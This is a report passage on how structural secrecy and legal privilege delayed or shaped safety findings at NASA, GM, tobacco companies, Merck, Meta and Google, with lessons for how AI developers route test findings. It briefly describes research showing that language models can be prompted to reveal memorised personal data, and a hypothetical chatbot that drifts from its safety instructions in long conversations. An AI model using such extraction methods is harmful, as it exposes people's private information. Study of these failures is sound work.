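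NASA also had safety staff whose job was to catch what the engineers missed. The staff depended on those engineers for most of their information, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers at Marshall challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Marshall managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the argument. In Vaughan's account, they thought they had settled the matter at their own level and that the rules required nothing more.

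Some readers will find Vaughan's account too kind to the managers. She studied a single agency, and she already knew the outcome. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting foam strikes in much the same way, and the official investigation blamed similar failures of communication. The investigation's finding is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Still, her account of how the reviews worked is detailed, and it doesn't depend on anyone having hidden anything.

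### What kind of secrecy a need-to-know group creates

Deliberate concealment means knowing a fact and withholding it from someone who would probably act on it. Vaughan found little of this at NASA. Lawyers restrict information on purpose when they set up a need-to-know group, but they are usually trying to keep a report from an opponent in court. Engineers outside the group lose access to it as a side effect, so the group only partly fits the definition of concealment.

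For that engineer, the result is much like structural secrecy, except that she may not even know there is a report to ask for. A NASA engineer curious about the O-rings could at least have asked a colleague at Marshall. But a need-to-know group is much easier to change than NASA's structure, because a company can redraw the group in an afternoon.

If lawyers leave the engineer out of the group because she would write the finding down or insist on a repair, they are using the group to conceal the finding. The membership list may look the same when they leave her out for a legitimate reason, so an outsider would have to know their reason to tell the difference.

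### The switch and the airbags

The Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car that GM began producing in 2004, had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key from "Run" to "Accessory". This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the airbags did not inflate in a crash. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

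In March 2014, GM's board asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He traced the defect to one engineer, who had approved a switch that took much less force to turn than GM's specification required.

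GM's engineers knew from the start that the Cobalt could stall while moving. They classed this as a customer convenience issue because they thought a driver could still control the car and restart it. Valukas found that the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that it also disabled the airbags. GM had designed the airbags to work that way, but no single group knew about both the stalling and its effect on the airbags.

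Because the problem was labeled "customer convenience", a repair had to be worth its price. GM turned down the engineers' proposals because "tooling cost and piece prices are too high". A congressman read those words aloud at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *GM Ignition Switch Recall* hearing in April 2014.

GM had a committee that should have noticed the connection with the airbags. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), it included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognise when a fault in one system affected another. On 1 March 2005 this committee received a presentation listing two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The day before, GM had told its dealers, but not its customers, that the car might stall. It suggested that drivers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

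Fear also played a part. Steven Oakley, who worked on notices to dealers, had replaced an inspector whose career stopped advancing after he raised safety concerns and sued the company. Oakley told Valukas's team that he felt pressure to describe problems as matters of convenience. A Bloomberg Businessweek article that a senator placed in the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) reports that Oakley put the word "stall" in a draft bulletin because he knew it would attract attention, and that GM's product investigators took it out.

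### A new switch with the old number

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one without giving it a new part number. Cars built with the new switch had far fewer airbag failures. GM's investigators could see from the crash data that something had changed around the 2008 model year. But their records showed the same switch throughout, and the engineer told them, wrongly, that he had never altered it, so they spent years looking for another explanation.

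Delphi, which made the switch, often changed parts without changing their numbers. Its chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, told senators that the company made about 120,000 engineering changes in 2013 and that only about 40 per cent of them involved a new number. This routine shortcut had hidden the change to the switch. AI developers could make the same mistake if they altered a chatbot's safety filter without recording a new version, because an investigator comparing complaints from before and after would have no reason to suspect the filter.

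### What GM's lawyers had

By February 2007, GM had a police report on file that explained why the airbags in a Cobalt had failed. The car had lost power in Wisconsin in October 2006 and hit a group of trees, killing two young women, Natasha Weigel and Amy Rademaker. Keith Young, a state trooper who reconstructed crashes, wrote that the ignition seemed to have moved to "Accessory" before the impact and that the front airbags had not inflated. GM's claims administrator put his report in what the company called a rumor file, and a paralegal sent a copy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. After that, according to Valukas, nobody in GM's legal department opened the report until about March 2014.

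The regulator also failed to act on its copy and on the other warnings it had, even though nobody there was protecting GM's legal privilege. Its own contractors had reported in 2006 and 2007 on fatal Cobalt crashes in which the ignition had turned off and the airbags had failed. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2015) found that the regulator had received data on the defect as early as 2003, though some of it lacked detail or was filed under inconsistent headings.

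Meanwhile, the crashes were leading to lawsuits. In January 2011, GM's lawyers discussed meeting the company's safety team, but they took six months to hold the meeting, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2015). In the meantime, they kept settling individual families' claims without help from the engineers, while the other cars stayed on the road.

In October 2010, July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013, outside lawyers warned GM that a jury might award punitive damages over its handling of the switch defect. Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, told senators that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014. The board had not heard about the warnings either. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Valukas found that the top executives, including Mary Barra, had learned of the defect only in December 2013, the month before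 she became chief executive.

The staff of Millikin, the general counsel, didn't tell him about the letter, though they could have done so without endangering privilege. A letter from outside lawyers about punitive damages is about as privileged as a document can be, but a general counsel belongs in any need-to-know group that the company's lawyers could draw up. Millikin later ordered his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, whatever the amount, which suggests that smaller settlements had not normally reached him.

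The lawyers' influence on note-taking is easier to connect with confidentiality. Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage of Valukas's report quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Valukas's team never found such an order. Employees had passed the supposed rule on to one another until they treated it as a real one. Lawyers who worry about discovery may therefore reduce what engineers write down without giving any instruction.

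Senators also read out GM's replies to NHTSA's questions about fatal crashes. Some cited attorney-client privilege, and one said that GM "opts not to respond". Barra believed that an engineering department, Product Investigations, had written the replies, which would mean that engineers had learned to use the lawyers' excuse for not answering.

### The expert who took two switches apart

Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued. An expert working for their lawyer took apart two switches, one from before the 2006 change and one from after it, and found that they differed. In an April 2013 deposition, the lawyer presented this finding to the engineer who had approved both switches. GM's investigators had been trying to understand the airbag problem for about six years without comparing the two versions.

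GM had learned from a lawsuit, as hospitals sometimes learn from malpractice claims, but only because an adversary had a strong reason to doubt its records. Anyone could buy the parts, so the expert could compare them without a confidential document. But an expert who wanted to compare two versions of a chatbot might first need a court order to get the retired one.

Millikin accepted that his legal staff knew enough after the deposition to make the engineers act, but GM took another ten months to announce the recall. According to MPR News, nobody at first told GM's recall committee about the deaths.

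### Dividing the blame

Senator Claire McCaskill told the July 2014 hearing that a culture of "lawyering up" had killed GM's customers. Valukas's findings support only part of that claim. The table groups the main failures by who was responsible, and its last column gives this report's own judgement on whether legal confidentiality contributed.

| What went wrong | Who was responsible | Did legal confidentiality contribute? |
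|---|---|---|
| GM used a switch below its own specification | One engineer | No |
| GM treated stalling as an inconvenience | Engineers and committees, with lawyers joining the discussion in 2005 | No |
| The new switch kept the old part number | The same engineer | No |
| The trooper's report went unread | Claims staff and lawyers | Probably not; it was badly filed |
| Employees took no notes at safety meetings | Employees who believed lawyers wanted none | Yes, though no order existed |
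| Lawyers waited six months to meet the safety team | Mostly the lawyers | No direct evidence |
| The general counsel did not hear of four warnings | His own legal staff | No; he could have seen them safely |
| The recall took ten months after the deposition | Lawyers, engineers and the recall process | No direct evidence |

ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers, faulted GM's lawyers for failing to spot patterns, take safety issues to more senior lawyers and hold meetings promptly. But these were mostly failures to do their jobs, and a legal department with no interest in secrecy could have made them all. Engineers made the mistakes that created the defect and hid its cause.

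Part of the delay may have been deliberate. In September 2015, federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from its regulator. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect. Prosecutors alleged in documents attached to their *Verified Complaint* (2015) that GM employees knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. Engineers and executives then took the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, so that they would have answers ready for the regulator and the press. GM paid $900 million and admitted failing to disclose the defect and misleading consumers, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.

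Until about 2011, the record looks a lot like Vaughan's account of NASA, in which the facts were scattered and the problem had a reassuring label. But from 2012, if the prosecutors were right, some of the people who understood the danger chose to keep it from the regulator. In their account, though, engineers and executives hid the danger to protect GM's business rather than to preserve a claim of privilege.

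### A report by the company's own lawyers

Valukas had professional ties to GM. Insurance Journal (2014) described his firm, Jenner & Block, as GM's outside counsel, and he signed the 2015 agreement with prosecutors as one of GM's attorneys. The cover of his report to the board was marked as privileged and attorney work product, although GM then made the report public.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that he had constructed "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It objected that he had accepted GM's view that the defect was an airbag problem, even though manufacturers had issued more than 300 recalls for stalling and GM had lost a court case on that point. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group also said he had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury that GM had reported to the regulator. Valukas said his team had read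 the reports on fatal crashes, but only to learn why the recall took so long.

Tim Murphy, who chaired the House inquiry, complained at a hearing that Valukas had also not established whether GM's lawyers deliberately withheld information during discovery in earlier lawsuits (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). A finding on this would have been the best evidence on whether legal tactics delayed the recall. Outsiders could not easily check, because Millikin refused to publish the documents Valukas had used or to unseal the settlements.

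A company's lawyers have little reason to invent failures by its legal department, so findings of such failures are fairly reliable. The conclusion that senior executives knew nothing until late 2013 deserves more suspicion because it was convenient for the company.

### Four hand-offs

Having to pass through several people was enough to make most of these warnings disappear, even if nobody at GM lied. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the losses add up.

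Suppose a tester tells a lawyer that a chatbot becomes dangerous in long conversations. The lawyer tells the general counsel, who tells the head of safety, who tells the engineer who can fix it. If each of these four hand-offs passes on the essential point with probability 0.9, the engineer hears it with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66 per cent of the time. If each hand-off takes two days, she hears it after eight.

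The multiplication assumes that slips at different hand-offs are independent, which is unrealistic because some findings are harder to pass on than others. Suppose half the findings are simple and survive each hand-off with probability 0.99, while the other half are complicated and survive with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but simple findings now reach the engineer about 96 per cent of the time and complicated ones about 43 per cent. The overall figure rises slightly, to 70 per cent, but the engineer probably needs the most help with complicated findings, and she misses more than half of those.

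If everyone forwards the same written report, nobody can garble the warning, although somebody may forget to send it. If the tester sends the report straight to the engineer, there is only one hand-off, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes two days. The engineer can also reread it, whereas the hacked companies whose lawyers preferred oral briefings had to rely on memory.

Writing a warning down does not ensure that anyone reads it. Trooper Young's report was clear and correct, and it reached GM within months of the crash, but it sat in a file for seven years because nobody had the job of reading it.

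### Who needs a finding at an AI developer

AI developers divide their work too, and they could easily repeat the mistake with the airbags. One team might know that a chatbot starts to lose track of its safety instructions after about forty messages, while another tests how it responds to suicidal users, but only in short conversations. Each team's results would look acceptable on their own, and only someone who saw both would realise that a suicidal user who talks all night is in danger.

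If lawyer-directed testers discovered this, different people would need different parts of the finding:

- To retrain the model, engineers need the full transcripts, so that they can write better examples, and a set of similar prompts to check that the training worked.
- To alter a safeguard, such as a filter that watches for talk of suicide, engineers need to know how long the conversations were and which replies got through. Product staff might decide to limit the length of conversations instead.
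- To delay a release, managers need the failure rate, its seriousness and an estimate of how long a repair will take. They can do without most of the transcripts.

A warning might go to a dozen people at first, and to more once the repair begins. The privilege belongs to the company, so no law forbids the company from telling them, but each extra reader adds to the risk of losing the privilege.

The company has a reasonable argument that all of these people belong in the need-to-know group. The court in *Upjohn* reasoned that lawyers must be able to advise the employees who carry out their advice. If a lawyer advises that releasing the chatbot without a better filter would be negligent, the engineer who builds the filter is one of those employees. *FirstEnergy* would also support the company, but the Capital One ruling would count against a long distribution list. A careful lawyer would record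 why each person needed the finding and send them only the part relevant to their work.

Legal privilege is hardest to defend when developers retrain a model. Training examples go into files that many engineers and a growing number of automated coding agents can open. Developers also reuse good test prompts on every later model. After a year of this, a lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that the prompts existed mainly for legal advice.

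One solution is to separate the legal analysis from the facts. The lawyer keeps her memo on liability within a small group, and the engineers get an ordinary technical report with the transcripts and the failure rate. GM's agreement with prosecutors contained something similar. Under the agreement, an independent monitor had to review, among other things, how well GM shared engineering analyses from lawsuits with the people who decided on recalls. GM could withhold privileged documents from the monitor, but it had to try to supply the information in them without waiving the privilege.

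The technical report would probably be open to discovery. A company that cannot accept this has to choose between protecting the transcripts and giving its engineers what they need. It should at least make that choice knowingly, not leave it to whoever draws up the distribution list.

GM's general counsel was entitled to see every warning but received none, so giving more people access would not have been enough. Someone has to be responsible for passing each finding on by a deadline. After the recall, GM made a senior lawyer the chief legal adviser to its new head of vehicle safety, who reported fatal crashes directly to CEO Mary Barra. An AI developer could similarly require its lawyers to report any serious finding to the person who approves releases within, say, two days, and require that person to record a decision before the model is released.

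## When company lawyers shape research into the company's own products

GM's lawyers mostly failed to pass on what others had discovered. Cigarette companies' lawyers went further and helped choose what scientists studied. Their case is extreme, but it is the best-documented example of lawyers shaping research into a client's own products.

### Lawyers in the tobacco laboratories

In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages from an anonymous sender. They were internal documents of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, and its parent, British American Tobacco (BAT). Glantz and his colleagues analysed them in five papers that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published together in July 1995.

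*Lawyer Control of Internal Scientific Research to Avoid Products Liability Lawsuits*, by Hanauer, Slade and colleagues, covers studies inside the tobacco companies. BAT's laboratories abroad sent reports to Brown & Williamson, and an American plaintiff could demand any report in its files. J. Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, planned to route the reports through lawyers so that the company could claim them as work product. In a 1985 memo, Wells listed some biological studies as "deadwood" that the company should remove from its files and perhaps send abroad. He also suggested that the research staff make no notes about the removal.

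*Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program*, by Bero, Barnes and colleagues, examines research the industry paid outside scientists to do. The Council for Tobacco Research, which the cigarette companies funded, told the public that independent scientists chose its grants. But lawyers picked many of its "special projects" without the usual scientific review. They favoured work that might help in court or that pointed to causes of disease other than smoking.

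Whoever sent the papers to Glantz may have picked the most damaging ones, and the researchers who analysed them were open opponents of the industry. But later lawsuits forced the companies to release millions more pages, and Judge Gladys Kessler reached much the same conclusion after hearing the companies' defence. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for about fifty years, and wrote of their lawyers that "they directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

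Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to study nicotine's effects on rats. He found that they would press a lever to get more of it, a common sign that a drug is addictive. Company lawyers visited his laboratory. In 1983 Philip Morris made him withdraw a paper that a scientific journal had accepted, and the next year it closed the laboratory. Besides keeping the paper's evidence against cigarettes out of the journal, the company prevented the experiments DeNoble would have done next.

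Some of the lawyers' correspondence became public through the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover advice sought or used to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. In 1998, a Minnesota judge used this exception to order cigarette companies to release about 39,000 documents they had withheld.

Leading AI developers publish long reports on their models' faults, while cigarette companies spent decades denying a danger that their own scientists had recognised. The tobacco papers are therefore weak evidence of how often lawyers at AI companies interfere with research. But they show that lawyers can protect a company from lawsuits most thoroughly by getting involved before an experiment begins.

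### Merck's lawyers and the Vioxx papers

Most company lawyers who comment on research do much more ordinary work. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of patients sued, and Merck claimed privilege for about 30,000 documents. Many were drafts of scientific papers, study proposals and marketing material that its in-house lawyers had commented on.

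Merck argued that the federal government regulates nearly everything a drug company says, so almost anything its lawyers reviewed raised a legal question. Judge Eldon Fallon appointed Paul Rice, a law professor and expert on privilege, to examine a sample of more than 2,000 documents. Rice agreed that regulation gave the lawyers a lot to advise on but still required Merck to show that each communication was mainly legal. He went through the lawyers' comments one by one and found that many dealt with grammar, style or the science. Fallon adopted his recommendations in August 2007.

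Rice's method suits AI safety research because lawyers may make very different kinds of comments on the same draft. Suppose a developer's lawyer reads a plan for testing how a chatbot talks to lonely teenagers. She warns that the phrase "known to cause dependence" could count as an admission in court, and in another comment she suggests leaving out users under sixteen. The warning is legal advice, but the suggestion changes the experiment, and a judge following Rice would want to know why she made it. Reading thousands of comments this closely is expensive, though, and few plaintiffs can get a court to do it.

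### Four conversations at Meta

The closest modern example is Meta's research on teenagers. It is more relevant to AI than the tobacco case because Meta makes software, including AI, and the research was about the safety of products already in use.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms do to young people. Meta began handing over documents the following January. During 2025, the District told Meta that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice, as lawyers who receive such material often must. Meta then "clawed back" the four, demanding their return on the grounds that they were privileged and had been released by mistake. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they weren't privileged.

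The four documents are messages between researchers, sent between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. In a third, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation they planned to give Meta's executives on the harmful content teenagers saw.

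Williams quoted the words "remove," "block," "limit" and "update" from the documents. These words came from the researchers' accounts of what lawyers had told them, and employees can misunderstand or exaggerate legal advice. At GM, for example, staff obeyed a ban on note-taking that nobody seems to have issued. But Williams noted that Meta did not dispute that the researchers' messages were accurate.

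### The crime-fraud ruling in Washington

The District made three arguments, and Williams rejected two of them. It argued that Meta's privilege log described the documents too vaguely, but by then she had read them, and both sides treated them as generally privileged. The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege by publicly discussing its research. In October 2021, Meta's president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then hides the results it dislikes. Williams held that a general public statement does not waive privilege unless it reveals particular legal advice. On this reasoning, an AI developer could publicly deny hiding safety research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

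Williams accepted the District's argument that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District's courts, the party seeking the documents needs only probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the client used the lawyer's help for a crime or fraud. The exception also covers other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". On 23 October 2025, Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in the federal lawsuits, and she ordered the company to hand over the documents within seven days.

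She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or misconduct. Some accounts of the ruling left out this caveat. Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that the conversations were routine and appropriate, and that it had not deleted or destroyed any research findings.

Meta asked her to reconsider, and in January 2026 she refused. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that she said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. She also gave a new reason, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

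### The same documents in California

Plaintiffs in the federal lawsuits also wanted the four documents. On 12 January 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused to apply the exception. He agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged, but he found no sign that anyone had destroyed evidence.

*An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through Kang's reasoning document by document. Researchers had discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but one of them wrote that "ultimately" the language had stayed the same. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study, and earlier ones were still in its files. Another conversation was about redesigning MYST, and Kang saw nothing in it about altering evidence. Researchers changed the slides for executives after lawyers suggested edits, but Meta still had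 the originals.

Kang ordered Meta to produce the older versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones. He left the question open in case Meta did not produce them or they turned out not to exist. State attorneys general tried again over a disputed slide deck, and in May he again ordered Meta to produce the original but kept the lawyers' messages privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

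On 15 January, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court also refused to apply the exception. She ruled that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish the findings, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could criticise the research and Meta's failure to publish it, but they could not see the legal advice behind those decisions.

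Meta then petitioned the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an unusual order that corrects a lower court before the case is over. The appeals court refused on 16 July 2026. In its order, quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court wrote that a writ would be justified "only if the record clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The judges therefore did not have to say whether they would have reached that conclusion themselves.

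| Date | Court | What happened to the four documents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | Meta had to hand them over | Probable cause that Meta used legal advice to obscure its liability |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court in northern California | They stayed privileged, but Meta had to produce older versions of the research | The older versions still existed |
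| 15 January 2026 | Los Angeles County Superior Court | They stayed privileged | Nobody had shown that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | The first order stood | Meta had not shown a clear and indisputable error |

The courts applied different law, and Kang had evidence that Williams had declined to consider, including employees' sworn statements that the lawyers had never told them to delete or alter data, results or conclusions. But the judges also disagreed about what counts as misconduct. Kang and Kuhl thought it required the lawyers to have helped destroy or hide evidence, while Williams thought it was enough that they had told researchers to change their work to make Meta harder to sue.

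### Is this just what lawyers do?

In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the Chamber and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, asked the appeals court to overturn the Washington ruling. They argued that lawyers constantly help clients avoid liability, and that nearly all such advice makes it harder to win a lawsuit against the client. If that counts as obscuring liability, little legal advice would remain confidential.

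Their examples are sensible. A lawyer might stop an employee from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" in her notes when she has no legal training. The groups warned that if companies cannot be sure such advice is confidential, employees may stop asking for it and censor themselves instead. They also objected that Williams had not connected the researchers' private messages to any false statement to the public. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which also supported Meta, similarly argued that Williams had never identified the crime or fraud that the lawyers were supposedly hired to further, according to LCJ's summary, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia*.

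The business groups are right that Williams's test is too vague. A lawyer who replaces "proves" with "suggests" in a report on 40 teenagers makes the report more accurate as well as safer in court. But most of the groups' examples are about wording, and the District had made the more serious complaint that lawyers told researchers to block or redesign a study because of lawsuits. If that happened, the lawyers were affecting what the company would know about its own product. The groups' only real answer is to quote Kuhl's view that privilege covers advice on the direction of research, which explains why an opponent may not read the advice but does not justify the advice.

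The District argued that the lawyers had interfered with the research to frustrate law enforcement investigations. In two of the documents, the researchers said the reason for removing parts of the research was that investigators might use it. Williams also stressed that the lawyers gave their advice after the federal lawsuits had begun. The timing makes the advice look worse, but a company under investigation also has especially good reason to ask its lawyers about every document it creates.

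### What a comparison of versions can and cannot reveal

Kang's solution of comparing older versions with newer ones works well for a slide deck. If the original includes a finding that a third of teenagers saw something harmful and the final version omits it, a jury can see both and draw its own conclusion without the lawyers' messages, though those might explain the change.

The comparison is much less useful for a study that researchers redesigned before collecting any data. The older proposal may show that they once planned to ask teenagers about, say, compulsive use late at night, but it can't show what the teenagers would have answered. Nobody has destroyed evidence, because the researchers never collected those answers. Privilege law deals with communications and existing documents, so a judge can correctly rule that a company lawyer's advice is privileged even if that advice made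 the study worthless.

The redesign may just as well have improved the study. Researchers sometimes propose leading questions or samples too small to support their conclusions, and a lawyer used to questioning expert witnesses may notice. To find out whether the lawyers distorted MYST, someone who understands survey research would have to compare the original and revised designs and judge which could better detect harm. None of the courts had to do this, including the one that ruled against Meta.

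AI researchers can repair this kind of gap more easily. An expert in 2026 cannot go back and survey teenagers in 2022, but she can run a missing test on an old model if she knows the test is missing and can get access to the model. Many AI teams keep their test prompts in systems that record every change, so she may see, for example, that someone deleted a whole category of prompts the week after a meeting with lawyers.

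### The trial in August 2026

Some of the arguments about Meta's research reached a jury in August, when four states took the company to trial in Oakland. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who said in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta asked Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block testimony about those conversations.

The judge refused to block all of Sattizahn's testimony and said she would consider each conversation with a lawyer separately. She said that a lawyer who comments on research still in progress is giving business advice, which is not privileged. She would not let Meta claim privilege for a lawyer "with a business hat on" who had told Sattizahn to change things, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She upheld privilege for one document that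 consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's testimony was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality rather than Facebook or Instagram.

Gonzalez Rogers explained how a witness could describe changes to research without revealing legal advice. Suppose a lawyer tells a researcher in a privileged message to change report A, and the company publishes the result as A1. The message stays confidential, but the researcher can tell the jury what was in A. This would help an AI tester whose failure rate had disappeared between drafts, but not one whose lawyer had cancelled the test before a report was written.

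Gonzalez Rogers's view is hard to reconcile with Kuhl's, although the two judges work in the same state. She attributed the conflict to the difference between federal and state privilege law. A lawyer's advice about a safety study could therefore be confidential in the state-court suits over GPT-4o but open to discovery in federal court.

When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 25 August, the states revealed that in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before he saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". "This is all news to me," Mosseri replied, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. This may have been the presentation in the four documents, since both were about teenagers' safety and were for executives.

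The lawyers had a plausible motive, since punitive damages can depend on what senior managers knew. But Mosseri was one of the few people who could have ordered changes to Instagram. If the states' account is right, he made decisions about teenagers' safety without data that his staff had tried to show him, and without knowing that anyone had removed it. An AI developer's lawyers could cause the same problem by removing a failure rate from the slides for the person who approves releases.

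The jury never decided whether that account was right. The next day, Meta settled the claims of 47 states and ended the trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, as reported in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement also covered the District's lawsuit, for at least $90 million, according to Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). That lawsuit, in which Williams found probable cause, will therefore not produce a verdict on the lawyers' conduct.

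Other plaintiffs are still fighting Meta over privilege. In September, a federal judge ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims for 300 documents after the plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the lawyers cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats were presumably a joke, but employees probably wouldn't joke about marking everything privileged unless they had often seen it done.

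### The exception in an AI case

The crime-fraud exception has also come up in a lawsuit about AI. Authors who accuse Meta of unlawfully using their books to train its models asked to see some of its lawyers' communications, and the judge agreed to read them in private. The *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the bar for such a review as "relatively low". Plaintiffs need only a good-faith reason to believe that the documents may support their claim.

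Getting the documents is harder. In September 2025, a magistrate judge in the same case found that the exception did not apply to a document written after the alleged crime was complete (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Discovery Order*). Advice cannot further a crime that has already finished. A lawyer's analysis of why a chatbot harmed someone last year would usually stay protected for this reason, unless it was part of a continuing cover-up. Advice to cancel a test before a launch may come early enough for the exception to apply, but the plaintiff would still have to connect it to a crime, a fraud or serious misconduct, and deciding not to test for something is rarely any of these.

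### Google's "sensitive topics"

Lawyers have edited AI research. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as analysing faces or emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

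The report came three weeks after Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet its standards. Gebru and many colleagues saw the company's objections as censorship.

Reuters described the lawyers' part in more detail in February 2021. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, and his colleagues had shown that language models can memorise personal information from their training data and repeat it in response to certain prompts. Carlini complained in an internal email that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and required the authors to delete references to Google's technology. He called this "Big Brother stepping in". Google replied that it had no problem with the subject and that the authors had used some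 legal terms inaccurately.

The lawyers made the paper sound calmer but left its central experiment in, so readers could still learn how to extract the information and try the attack on other models. Deleting the references to Google's own systems mattered more, because it gave readers less reason to ask whether Google's products had the same fault. The requirement to consult lawyers before starting on a subject could have had an even larger effect, but Reuters did not report how many projects it stopped. After the protests, Google promised to improve its review process.

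### Publication review in 2025 and 2026

Lawyers are less prominent in more recent reports of publication review at AI companies. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, who said it had become harder to publish. The company held back some papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

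In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with unwelcome conclusions, such as that AI could destroy jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI that September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

Competition and public relations can explain these cases without lawyers or privilege, so legal confidentiality isn't necessarily the reason when an AI company fails to publish something. A senior data analyst at Meta gave a Tennessee jury another reason in August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The analyst said outsiders would misinterpret the company's user research, as they had after a famous leak. Testers of AI models may also fear that outsiders would misinterpret a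 high failure rate on prompts designed to cause failures.

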